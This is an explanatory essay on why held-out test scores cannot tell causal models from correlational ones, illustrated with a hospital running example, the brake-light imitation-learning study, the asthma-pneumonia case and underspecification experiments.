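# Why a held-out test set cannot tell a causal model from a correlational one, and how imbalanced data makes this worse

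## Training, testing and what makes a model causal

Supervised machine learning fits a prediction rule, or model, to examples that include the right answer. Each example pairs an input X (such as a photograph or a patient's record) with a label Y (the animal in the photograph or the diagnosis). The model predicts the label of a new input from the input's features, which are the properties the model can use. Some features cause the label, and others are correlated with it for another reason. Developers mostly judge a model by how often it predicts correctly on examples that were not used in training, and this measure does not show whether the model relies on causes.

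People made predictions without knowing causes long before computers. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) begins with the life table that the astronomer Edmund Halley computed in 1693 from the parish records of Breslau. In the table, 436 of 445 people alive at 40 were still alive at 41, so a person of 40 had about a 2% chance of dying within the year. Halley could use such figures to price an annuity without knowing what people died of. The king of England was selling annuities at the time, but prices based on the Breslau table would be accurate for English buyers only if they died at about the same rates as the people of Breslau.

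### The random split and the held-out score

A developer usually starts with one dataset and splits it at random, perhaps four fifths for training and one fifth for testing. The training algorithm uses only the training set. The developer uses the rest, called the held-out test set, only to score the finished model.

A loss function ℓ measures how wrong each prediction is. The simplest one gives 0 for a right guess and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. Training searches the rules that a given type of model can express for the one with the smallest average loss on the training examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). *Validation and Testing*, a set of Duke University lecture slides, equates training with ERM but warns that a good fit is not enough. A model that stored every training example with its label would reach zero training loss and could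 be useless on new examples.

The quantity of interest is the risk, the average loss over every case the data source could produce, weighted by how often each case occurs.

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here f is the model and E is the average over the distribution of (X, Y) pairs. Nobody knows that distribution, so nobody can compute R(f). The held-out score estimates it from n test examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

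*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical study of what conclusions test scores can support, gives three conditions that together make this a sound estimate. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each example is drawn separately from the same distribution. There must also be enough of them.

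How many is enough follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the held-out guarantee from it. Fix a model whose loss lies between 0 and 1, then draw n test examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.014. A measured error rate of 10% therefore puts the true rate between 8.6% and 11.4%, with 95% confidence. The formula doesn't depend on how the model works, so it applies equally to a neural network with a billion parameters and to a rule of thumb.

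In model selection, developers usually train several models, which differ in design, in settings or only in the random numbers that start the training, and keep the one with the best held-out score. The guarantee still applies, with a slightly wider margin of error. For 100 candidates fixed in advance, the same 10,000 examples are enough to estimate all 100 error rates at once to within about 2 percentage points.

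Testing gets harder when developers look at the scores, adjust their models and test again on the same data, because the models then depend on the test set. LORIA's *Estimating the risk with a test sample* therefore rules out using test data to tune settings as well as to train, and many developers set aside a third portion, the validation set, for choices made during development. Freiesleben and Zezulka think some reuse is tolerable, though it may widen the error bounds considerably. They cite a 2019 study of ImageNet, an image collection that researchers had used for years to compare models. Recht and colleagues collected new test images by following the original procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking held, and Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to small differences in how the images were collected rather than to the years of reuse.

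Under these conditions, a held-out score guarantees average performance on future draws from the distribution that produced the test set. The random split makes the training and test examples alike, but it has no effect on the cases the model is used on later. It is an assumption that those cases come from the same distribution, and Freiesleben and Zezulka add that no direct test of the i.i.d. assumption exists.

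An environment is a setting that produces data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a region or a period. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, write Rᵉ(f) for the risk of model f in environment e, so a model has a separate risk for each environment. They also point out that shuffling discards information about how environments differ. The NIST handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, but MNIST, the popular data set made from them, was shuffled so that its training and test sets have similar mixes of writers. Two random portions of a pooled data set always follow the distribution of the pool. Data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD).

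### Seeing a value and setting it

*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses the boiler pressure gauge on an espresso machine to distinguish two quantities. Let X be the gauge's reading and Y the pressure in the boiler. P(Y | X = 0) is the distribution of the pressure when the gauge happens to read zero. If the gauge works, the pressure is then close to zero. P(Y | do(X = 0)) is the distribution of the pressure after somebody has broken the gauge and fixed its needle at zero. Breaking the gauge doesn't affect the boiler, so P(Y | do(X = 0)) equals P(Y), the usual distribution of the machine's pressure.

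The do operator marks an intervention, in which someone sets a variable from outside and cuts its link to its usual causes. If someone sets the needle of a pressure gauge by hand, the pressure no longer moves it. As long as nobody tampers with the gauge, its reading predicts the pressure very well, and a held-out test would confirm this. But even a long list of readings and pressures fits equally well with the pressure moving the needle and with the needle moving the pressure. To tell the two apart, we need to know something about how the gauge works, or move the needle and see whether the pressure changes.

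Answering such questions in general takes a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, one for each variable, of the form

Xᵢ := fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, noiseᵢ)

where the parents are the direct causes of Xᵢ and the noise stands for everything left out. An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others alone; running the altered set gives the distribution that would follow. With some extra steps the same equations also answer counterfactual questions, about what would have happened to this particular boiler on this particular morning.

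In *Quantitative probing*, Grünbaum, Stern and Lang (2022) call any model that answers interventional questions a causal model, and they argue that the train/test split cannot validate one. The test examples come from the process as it stands, but the model has to predict what happens when someone changes it.

"Causal model" also has a less demanding meaning, which applies when it is contrasted with a correlational model. In this sense, a causal model is a predictor that relies only on causal features. Like any other predictor, it takes an input and returns a label, and anyone can score it on held-out data. It does not need an equation for anything except the label. A correlational model is a predictor that relies on correlates, either alone or together with causal features. Correlates are features that are associated with the label in the collected data but are not causal features.

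### When the label causes the input

A causal feature, in the basic sense, is a direct cause of the label. This definition works well for predicting an illness from exposure to an infection, but it is hard to apply to images because often nothing in the image causes the label.

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) use the example of the handwritten digits in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. A person intends to write a 7, the intention makes the hand move, and the movement leaves an image, so the label comes first and the pixels are its effect. The paper calls predicting a cause from its effect anticausal, and predicting an effect from its cause causal. Reading the boiler pressure off the gauge is also an anticausal task. In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Schölkopf looks back at this work and recalls that classifiers seemed to predict causes from effects more often than the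 other way round.

The direction matters if, as Schölkopf and colleagues assume, the process that turns a cause into its effect does not depend on how common each cause is. P(Y | X) can then stay the same in a causal task when the mix of inputs changes, but in an anticausal task it generally changes when the mix of labels does. Suppose that one in ten 7s and one in twenty 1s are written as the same ambiguous stroke. If people write the two digits equally often, such a stroke is a 7 two times out of three. If 1s become four times as common as 7s, it is a 7 only one time in three, even though nobody's handwriting has changed.

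The paper by Arjovsky and colleagues closes with an invented dialogue about whether image recognition runs in this direction. One student objects that most image labels come from annotators who look at the picture and write down a word, so the pixels cause the label and the task is causal. The other student gives the example of an X-ray labelled with the result of a biopsy on the same patient, where nobody derived the label from the image. Each seems right about their own case, because the answer depends on where a data set got its labels.

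Most recognition tasks don't require settling this dispute, because the second clause of the definition says that a causal feature may also be the property used to assign the label. For a digit, that property is the shape of the stroke, whether we consider the writer or the annotator, and the colour of the ink is at best a correlate. In a thought experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. The shape of the animal is the causal feature and the landscape is the correlate. The definition fits the biopsy case less well, because the property that decides the label is in the tissue and the shadow on the X-ray is an effect of it. Somebody has to judge which of the tumour's effects count as signs of the tumour itself.

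Many researchers call correlates "spurious features". *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) avoids the word "spurious" because when the label causes the feature, the correlation between them is not spurious. The term "correlate" does not specify why the feature and the label go together.

### A running example

Three variables, each either 0 or 1, are enough to put these terms to work. C is a cause of the label Y, and Y in turn causes S, so the causal graph is C → Y → S. One may picture a hospital in which C is exposure to an infection, Y is illness, and S is a red tag that the staff hang on the beds of the ill. The structural equations are:

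- C := 0 or 1, with equal chances
- Y := C with probability 0.8, otherwise 1 − C
- S := Y with probability 0.9, otherwise 1 − Y

Among exposed patients, 80% fall ill, compared with 20% of unexposed patients. The staff tag 90% of patients correctly, and their errors are independent of exposure. Each variable is split evenly between its two values, so a random guess at the label is right half the time.

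The causal model uses only C and predicts that Y equals C. The correlational model uses only S and predicts that Y equals S. Given enough data, ERM would return each of these rules from its one feature, because most patients with C = 1 have Y = 1, and so do most patients with S = 1. In the notation of interventions, P(Y = 1 | C = 1) and P(Y = 1 | do(C = 1)) are both 0.8, because nothing else connects exposure with illness here. P(Y = 1 | S = 1) is 0.9, but P(Y = 1 | do(S = 1)) is only 0.5, because hanging a tag on a bed does not make the patient ill.

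In a second hospital, the same red tag marks patients who are well enough to go home, and S agrees with Y in only 10% of cases. The equation for S becomes "Y with probability 0.1, otherwise 1 − Y", and the other two equations stay the same. S still depends on Y, so this is a softer change than do(S = 1), which would put a tag on every bed.

Arjovsky and colleagues count such changes as valid interventions only if, among other conditions, the expected label given its direct causes stays the same. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies that condition to text classification. The second hospital meets this condition because exposure leads to illness there exactly as often as in the first.

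The example is similar to Coloured MNIST but simpler. Arjovsky and colleagues built that task from the MNIST digit images. They labelled each image by whether its digit was below 5, then reversed a quarter of the labels at random. They then coloured each image red or green according to its resulting label, but reversed the colour for 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The digit corresponds to C and the colour to S.

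For every 1,000 patients, the equations give the following numbers in the two hospitals:

| | Collected data | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| C and S both agree with Y | 720 | 80 |
| Only C agrees with Y | 80 | 720 |
| Only S agrees with Y | 180 | 20 |
| Neither agrees with Y | 20 | 180 |

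## When the correlational model scores higher

Of every 1,000 patients in the first hospital, the rule that follows the red tag gets 900 right and the rule that follows exposure gets 800 right. A developer who keeps the model with the best held-out score will keep the tag. The same can happen wherever a correlate carries information that the recorded causes lack. The argument has three premises:

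1. A held-out score depends only on the model's predictions and on the joint distribution of the collected data.
2. The best possible score belongs to the predictor that uses every feature carrying information about Y, whatever the feature's causal role.
3. A model limited to causes therefore scores no better than that predictor, and it scores worse whenever a correlate adds information.

### What the score depends on

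The held-out score is the average of ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the test examples, so it depends only on the predictions and the labels, not on why a feature and a label go together. Grünbaum and colleagues describe a model tested this way as a black box that answers queries.

Suppose we reverse the arrows in the running example, so that S → Y → C. S is now 0 or 1 with equal probability, Y copies S with probability 0.9, and C copies Y with probability 0.8. For example, S could be a contaminated red blanket and C a rash. Each combination of the three values is exactly as common as before, so the two rules still score 90% and 80%. But the rule that follows S is now the causal model, and the rule that follows C is the correlational one. As with the pressure gauge, the data fit both directions. *Statistical Inference and Data Mining* (Glymour, Madigan and colleagues, 1996) describes this problem for causal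 graphs in general.

### Why the best predictor ignores causal roles

The rules that take both C and S as inputs include every rule that uses only C, since a rule may ignore S. The best rule that takes both inputs is therefore at least as good as the best rule that uses C alone. This holds for any loss function and any number of features, and it is enough to establish premise 2.

The best predictor can even give weight to a feature that has no correlation with the label. Glymour and colleagues give an example with two recorded features, X₁ and X₂, and two unrecorded variables, T and Q:

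- Y = aT + noise
- X₁ = bT + cQ + noise
- X₂ = dQ + noise

Neither X₁ nor X₂ influences Y, and X₂ does not even share a cause with it. With enough data, a linear regression of Y on the two features still gives both of them significant weights. If every coefficient and every variance is 1, the weights are 0.4 for X₁ and −0.2 for X₂. X₁ helps predict Y because it contains T, but it also contains Q, which is irrelevant to Y. X₂ measures Q, so subtracting some of X₂ removes part of Q from X₁. Anyone who read the weights as causal effects would conclude that raising X₂ lowers Y.

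Glymour and colleagues also describe a real case from research on lead and children's intelligence. Herbert Needleman and his colleagues had measured lead in the teeth of more than 200 children, along with many other variables. A regression of verbal IQ on these variables left six significant predictors, including lead. In 1996, Richard Scheines reanalysed the correlations, allowing for unrecorded causes, and concluded that three of the six could have no influence on IQ, although including them was still correct for linear prediction. He then estimated the effect of lead without those three and found that lead very probably reduces verbal IQ.

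### The size of the penalty

How much a model loses by leaving out the correlates depends on the loss function. Under squared loss, (Y − f)², the best predictor from C and S is the conditional mean E[Y|C,S], which for a 0/1 label is the probability that Y = 1. For any rule g that uses only C, the expected loss splits into two parts:

E[(Y − g(C))²] = E[(Y − E[Y|C,S])²] + E[(E[Y|C,S] − g(C))²]

There is no cross term, because for any fixed C and S the error Y − E[Y|C,S] averages to zero. The first part is the loss of the best predictor from both features, and no choice of g affects it. The second part is smallest when g(C) = E[Y|C]. The penalty for using only causes is therefore

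E[(E[Y|C,S] − E[Y|C])²]

In words, it is the average squared distance that the best prediction moves when someone who already knows C learns S.

Log loss applies to models that give a probability for each label. It is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred, so a confident mistake costs a lot. The lowest expected log loss with C alone is the conditional entropy H(Y|C), the uncertainty about Y that remains once C is known. With both features it is H(Y|C,S). The difference is the conditional mutual information,

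I(Y; S | C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,S)

which is the number of bits that S adds about Y for someone who already knows C.

Neither penalty can be negative. For a 0/1 label, both are zero exactly when S adds no information about Y once C is known. The Markov condition, which Glymour and colleagues trace to work by Harry Kiiveri and T. P. Speed in 1982, helps to identify such cases. It holds that a variable is independent of everything except its own effects once its direct causes are known. If C contained every direct cause of the label, a correlate could add information only if it were an effect of the label, as the red tag is. Real records usually leave out some causes, and then a correlate can also add information as a proxy for a missing one.

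Accuracy is a coarser measure because extra information affects it only by changing a prediction. If the staff tagged only 70% of patients correctly, the tag would still add about 0.08 bits, but exposure would be the better predictor whenever the tag and exposure disagreed. The best classifier would therefore score 80% with or without the tag.

### Choosing between the two rules

In the running example the tag is right 90% of the time, and the chance of illness in the first hospital is:

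- 97% for patients who are exposed and tagged
- 69% for patients who are tagged but not exposed
- 31% for patients who are exposed but not tagged
- 3% for patients who are neither

A classifier with both features would predict illness for exactly the tagged patients, just like the rule that uses only the tag. Exposure still improves the predicted probabilities, so the two differ in log loss. The table gives the scores of the best model for each set of features, fitted in the first hospital and then used unchanged in the second, where the tag agrees with illness only 10% of the time. Log loss is in bits, and lower is better.

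| Features used | Accuracy, first hospital | Log loss, first hospital | Accuracy, second hospital | Log loss, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 80% | 0.72 | 80% | 0.72 |
| Tag | 90% | 0.47 | 10% | 3.00 |
| Both | 90% | 0.36 | 10% | 2.18 |

The causal model, which uses only exposure, has a log loss of 0.72 bits, about 0.36 bits higher than the model with both features. Its expected squared loss is 0.160, compared with 0.075 for the model with both features, a difference of about 0.085. All three measures rank the causal model last in the first hospital, but it is the only model whose scores carry over to the second. Assigning every patient in the second hospital a 50% chance of illness would give a log loss of 1 bit, which is lower than that of either model that uses the tag.

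More test data will not correct the choice, because the tag rule's true accuracy on patients from the first hospital is 10 points higher than the exposure rule's. With only 100 test patients, the tag rule scores higher about 97 times in 100. With 10,000, it is practically certain to score higher.

### The brake light

The second hospital in this example reverses the tag by construction. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies systems in which a similar failure occurs without anyone redesigning the environment. These systems use behavioural cloning. The training data pair what an expert, such as a human driver, observed at each moment with what the expert did, and a network learns to predict the action from the observation. When the network is put to use, its prediction becomes the action. The label is the expert's action, and the causal features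 are the parts of the observation that the expert responds to.

De Haan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two networks that learn to drive from camera images. The first network's images include the dashboard, where an indicator lights up as soon as the driver brakes. The second network has the same design, but the dashboard is masked in its images. Both reach a low training loss. On the road, the second network drives well and the first does not, because the first has learned to brake only when the light is on. Braking usually lasts for more than an instant, so in recordings of a human driver a lit indicator is an excellent sign that the driver is braking. When the first network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes.

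De Haan and colleagues built working versions of the brake-light thought experiment in five standard tasks. These were MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The expert demonstrations came from programs that had already learned each task by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward). The researchers then trained networks of identical design on two versions of these demonstrations. One version included the expert's previous action, as an extra number in the observation for MountainCar and Hopper, and as a small symbol drawn on the screen for the Atari games. The other version replaced the extra number with random noise and left the game screen unchanged.

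All the networks reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. The networks that didn't see the previous action earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that did see it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed altogether. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action had the lower loss on held-out demonstrations but earned the lower reward in play, so a developer choosing by validation loss would have picked the worse player. Where both validation losses were close to zero, a developer would have had hardly any basis for choosing between the networks.

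MountainCar shows why a model might rely on the previous action. On its own, the previous action carries 0.65 bits of information about the expert's next action, compared with 0.71 and 0.38 bits for the two actual causes. De Haan and colleagues also examined whether a causal discovery algorithm, which infers causal graphs from patterns of independence in recorded data, could have identified the causes. The standard test checks whether a variable still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. For all three variables, that information was below 0.03 bits, so the test would have suggested that none of them was a cause. The true causes failed the test because the car's current state follows from its previous state and action, so the current state adds almost no information.

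In these tasks the researchers planted the correlate themselves. De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from a more natural setting, a 2019 paper by Dequan Wang and colleagues on learning to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Both networks in that paper saw an overhead view of the road, and one also received the car's recent positions. Perplexity measures how badly a network predicts the expert's held-out actions. These figures are presumably its logarithm, since perplexity as usually defined cannot fall below 1, but lower is better either way.

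| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with the history predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse on all three measures. The spreads for interventions and collisions are wide, so the gap in distance is more striking. De Haan and colleagues attributed the difference to causal confusion. Their explanation is plausible, since a car's recent path shows what the driver has just been doing, but the table alone cannot rule out other reasons why a longer input might make driving worse.

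The driving network fails because its actions change its inputs. The expert's decisions determined whether the brake light was on in the demonstrations, but the network's actions determine it during use, so the old link between the light and good driving no longer holds. De Haan and colleagues treat this as an intervention on the observation. A policy, meaning a rule from observations to actions, is safe against such changes if it matches P(A | do(X)), the expert's response to an observation set from outside. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner that matches this response for every observation must have the correct causal graph.

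Their remedy therefore uses interventions to find the causes. If an observation consists of n separate variables, each of which either is or is not a cause of the expert's action, there are 2ⁿ possible graphs. De Haan and colleagues train a single network on all of them by hiding a random selection of the variables at each step and telling the network which ones are hidden. This gives a policy for every graph. They then have two ways to choose among the policies:

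- In policy execution, they let a policy act for one episode, record its total reward, and use a linear regression to estimate which variables raise the reward when the policy can see them. Later episodes favour the more promising graphs.
- In expert queries, they collect the states on which the policies disagree most and ask the expert what to do in each.

In MountainCar and Hopper, policy execution identified the correct causes and came close to the reward of networks that were never given the previous action, after tens of episodes. Expert queries also identified the correct causes in these two tasks but closed only part of the gap in reward. DAgger, an established method that repeatedly asks the expert about states the learner reaches, needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards. Policy execution also helped in all three Atari games,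 but expert queries were ineffective there.

The remedy also depends on having variables that can be hidden one at a time. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered the reward somewhat. When they deliberately mixed the three MountainCar variables, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy execution and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. They tested the method only in these fairly simple settings and left real driving to future work. But both versions of the method use evidence from outside the demonstrations to identify the causal policy, whereas in Pong the wrong network had scored better on the held-out demonstrations.

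### Asthma and pneumonia

A well-known medical case has the same structure. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Clinical experts chose 46 variables that might be relevant to survival. The researchers trained the models on a random 70% of the records and tested them on the remaining 30%. They wanted to find patients who could safely stay at home, so they measured how many of the patients predicted to survive had died.

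Asthma appears in that study only as one of the 46 variables. The story about it comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose lead author had also worked on the earlier project. The paper reports that a rule-learning program trained on one of the project's pneumonia datasets produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. The rule described the data correctly. Patients with asthma who developed pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than the general population's. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that patients with a history of asthma often seek care sooner. Without hospital treatment, they are at much higher risk than other patients.

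The project's logistic regression learned the same thing about asthma. Caruana and colleagues are sure that its neural networks did too, but this is an inference, since nobody could find the rule by reading a network's weights. They also trained a newer type of model on the 14,199 records, one that adds up a separate curve for each feature so that a doctor can inspect each curve. In this model, asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. The abstract of an AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, also lists heart disease. Nobody had noticed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease in the 1990s, because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about them.

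All of these patterns raise the held-out score. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and received similar care, so a model that assigns asthmatics a low risk predicts their survival correctly. Caruana (2022) notes on a later slide that predicting such things gives the model high accuracy on the test set.

The possible repairs illustrate premise 3. Caruana and colleagues mention dropping the asthma feature, retraining without the asthmatic patients, and changing the weight on asthma by hand. Dropping the feature cannot raise the best score attainable on such a test set, and may lower it. It may also fail to remove the pattern, because a retrained model can shift weight onto related features, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, which were also among the variables. In a logistic regression or the newer model, someone who knows medicine can find the asthma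 term and correct it. The project's researchers decided against using neural networks on patients mainly because nobody could tell what else in the networks needed correcting.

Asthma is hard to classify as either a causal feature or a correlate because it affects survival in two ways. It harms patients through the lungs, but it also prompts doctors to give care that helps them. The records show the combined effect, and the model has no feature for the care. The effect it learns for asthma is therefore correct only while doctors keep responding to asthma as they did before.

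### Was the neural network's lead an accident?

Glymour and colleagues make another claim about held-out scores from the same pneumonia research. They write that a neural network outperformed several other methods, but only because of how the data happened to be divided into training and test sets. They say that when the researchers repeated the comparison on other random divisions, the network's average performance was comparable to that of logistic regression. Clark Glymour also co-authored the study by Cooper and colleagues, so one would expect that study to contain the evidence.

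That study only partly supports the claim. On the original division, Cooper and colleagues found no significant difference between logistic regression and any other method, including the neural network. The test set had 4,352 patients, but they estimated that a reliable comparison with logistic regression would take between about 27,000 and 2.6 million, depending on the method and on how many patients it predicted would survive. They tried ten more random divisions for the neural network, and it did somewhat worse on average, which suggests that the original test set happened to be easy. But they report no such repetition for logistic regression. The original comparison may also have slightly favoured logistic regression, because the preliminary selection of its variables used all the records, including the test cases.

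Caruana and colleagues still describe neural networks as the most accurate models in the project. They report the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. The networks scored 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset and were about 0.02 ahead on the dataset of 14,199 patients. The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other, because these networks were multitask, meaning they were trained to predict several outcomes at once, and Cooper and colleagues used a different measure. It remains unproven whether the networks' lead was an accident.

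The answer makes little difference to the asthma problem. A lucky division is a sampling error, and averaging over many divisions removes it. But the link between asthma and survival is present throughout the records, so every large random division will contain it. Logistic regression also learned the link, so choosing the simpler model would not have avoided the problem.

### When prediction is enough

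All of these models are arguably fine as predictors. The tag does indicate who is ill in the first hospital, and asthmatics in the records did survive more often. If someone only wants accurate predictions for more cases of the same kind, the correlational model is the better choice, and ranking it higher on held-out score is correct.

The objection is correct for prediction within one distribution, which Glymour and colleagues also separate from prediction under an intervention. Caruana says the unrepaired pneumonia model suits a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they will actually receive. That estimate should include the benefits of intensive care for asthmatics, as long as the insurer's use of the estimate does not change who receives the care.

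So the new cases must come from the same distribution as the collected data, and using the predictions must not change how the features and labels come about. Both conditions hold when an administrator in the first hospital counts red tags to decide how much medicine to order, because the order doesn't affect who is ill or how the staff hand out tags. But many models are built to guide decisions about the outcome they predict, so the second condition fails.

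The pneumonia model was meant for a decision of this kind. The records supply P(death | asthma), the death rate of asthmatics under the usual care. A doctor deciding whether to send an asthmatic patient home needs P(death | asthma, do(home treatment)). Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. The model reports a 5% risk, so the doctor sends the patient home, where the risk is 20%. The 5% prediction would still match the death rate in held-out records, because the asthmatics in those records received intensive care.

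Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. The project needed this assumption because its data covered only hospital patients. The assumption fails for patients such as asthmatics.

The brake light and the asthma rule are both informative because a person was already making the decision that the model is supposed to take over or guide. The light shows that the driver has decided to brake, and the low death rate among asthmatics reflects the doctors' decision to treat them intensively. The red tag would fail in the same way if the hospital let the model take over diagnosis, because the staff could no longer base the tags on their own judgement of who is ill.

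Cooper and colleagues ruled out the most direct test of the pneumonia models, randomly assigning patients to hospital or home, because some severely ill people would not get the care they needed. They proposed randomising the clinicians instead, so that some would decide with the model's help and others without it. If the first group treated more patients at home and its patients did at least as well, this would be evidence that the model was useful. A trial like this measures what happens when people act on the predictions, which a test set drawn at random from the old records cannot do.

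## When the two models score the same

The rule that followed the red tag beat the rule that followed exposure because the tag carried information about illness that exposure lacked. A correlate that adds no information can still predict as well as the cause. Suppose that in the first hospital everyone exposed falls ill, nobody else does, and the staff tag exactly those who are ill. The records then contain only two kinds of patient: those who are exposed, ill and tagged, and those who are none of these. A rule must be right about both kinds to score 100%, but it can give any answer for a patient who is tagged without being exposed, or exposed without being tagged. Four rules therefore score 100%. The table lists them with their accuracy in a second hospital, where exposure still decides who falls ill but the tag agrees with illness in only 10% of cases.

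| The rule predicts illness for patients who are | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| exposed | 100% | 100% |
| tagged | 100% | 10% |
| both exposed and tagged | 100% | 55% |
| exposed or tagged, or both | 100% | 55% |

Leaving out the tag now adds no error, so the causal model is one of four rules tied for the best. But ERM has no criterion for choosing it over the other three, and a larger test set would not separate them, because all four have the same true error rate in the first hospital.

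The two models can tie even when neither predicts perfectly. If exposure leads to illness only 80% of the time and staff tag patients because they were exposed, both the exposure rule and the tag rule score 80%.

### Structural and underspecified failures

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same held-out score. This is a problem when those models behave differently on data from elsewhere. In an underspecified failure, a model that didn't use the correlate could have scored just as well on the held-out set. They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which a model must use the correlate to get the best held-out score. One of their examples of a structural failure, much like the red tag, is a network for diagnosing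 skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions.

The two kinds of failure should look different when someone repeats the training. If the best score requires the correlate, every good run will use it and fail elsewhere in the same way. If the correlate is optional, some runs may use it more than others. D'Amour and colleagues therefore trained the same model several times, changing only something arbitrary, usually the random seed (the number that starts the computer's random choices). They checked that the held-out scores were nearly equal, then compared the models on stress tests, which use inputs chosen or altered to reveal what a model relies on.

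### An epidemic and a thousand genetic scores

Underspecification does not require a neural network. D'Amour and colleagues begin with a standard epidemic model that has two unknown numbers. In a population of N people, S are still susceptible and I are infected. The rate at which an infected person passes on the disease is β, and D is the average time for which they stay infectious. The number of infected people changes at the rate

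dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

Early in an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the right-hand side is about (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the early case counts determine only that difference. For example, the growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 per day and D is 10 days, and also if β is 0.7 per day and D is 2 days. But under the same equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the 10-day infectious period, and less than 5% with the 2-day one.

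D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic from this model, so the model they fitted had exactly the right form. They estimated β and D from the early infections, starting from a guess and improving it step by step. The forecast depended on the starting guess for D, and two fits that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. Epidemiologists address this with other evidence, such as how the virus develops in patients. Both fits describe the same causal process, so underspecification is a wider problem than choosing between causes and correlates.

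Geneticists face this choice when they build a polygenic risk score, which predicts a trait by adding up small contributions from many genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so a variant that affects the trait is almost interchangeable in the data with neighbours that do not. Researchers often sort such variants into clusters and keep one from each.

D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for the pressure inside the eye, each using different variants to represent the clusters. They used data from UK Biobank, a large health database, and trained the scores on mostly British participants. The scores had similar errors on held-out British participants, but their errors varied far more on participants classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between the two sets of errors was only 0.135, where 1 means the scores ranked the same in both groups and 0 means the rankings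 were unrelated. A standard method for picking the variants did slightly better than random picks on the British participants, but no better on the non-British participants.

A likely reason is that variants that occur together in one population do so less reliably in another. The experiment does not establish this, because D'Amour and colleagues did not identify which variants were causal. It does show that performance on the British test set was nearly useless for choosing which genetic score to use on the other group.

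### The same network, trained fifty times

Large neural networks often have more adjustable weights than training examples, so many different settings can fit the data perfectly. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network in which some weights stay at their random starting values. Two such networks have nearly the same error on new data from the training distribution. A small shift in the inputs, chosen to target one network, can triple that network's error while leaving the other's almost unchanged.

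The experiments on photographs used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet. Only the random seed differed between copies, so any differences in their behaviour arose by chance. The experiments also used a larger model called BiT, which had already learned from about 300 million images and was trained further on ImageNet 30 times. The stress tests used ImageNet pictures with strong artificial corruptions, and ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

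| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

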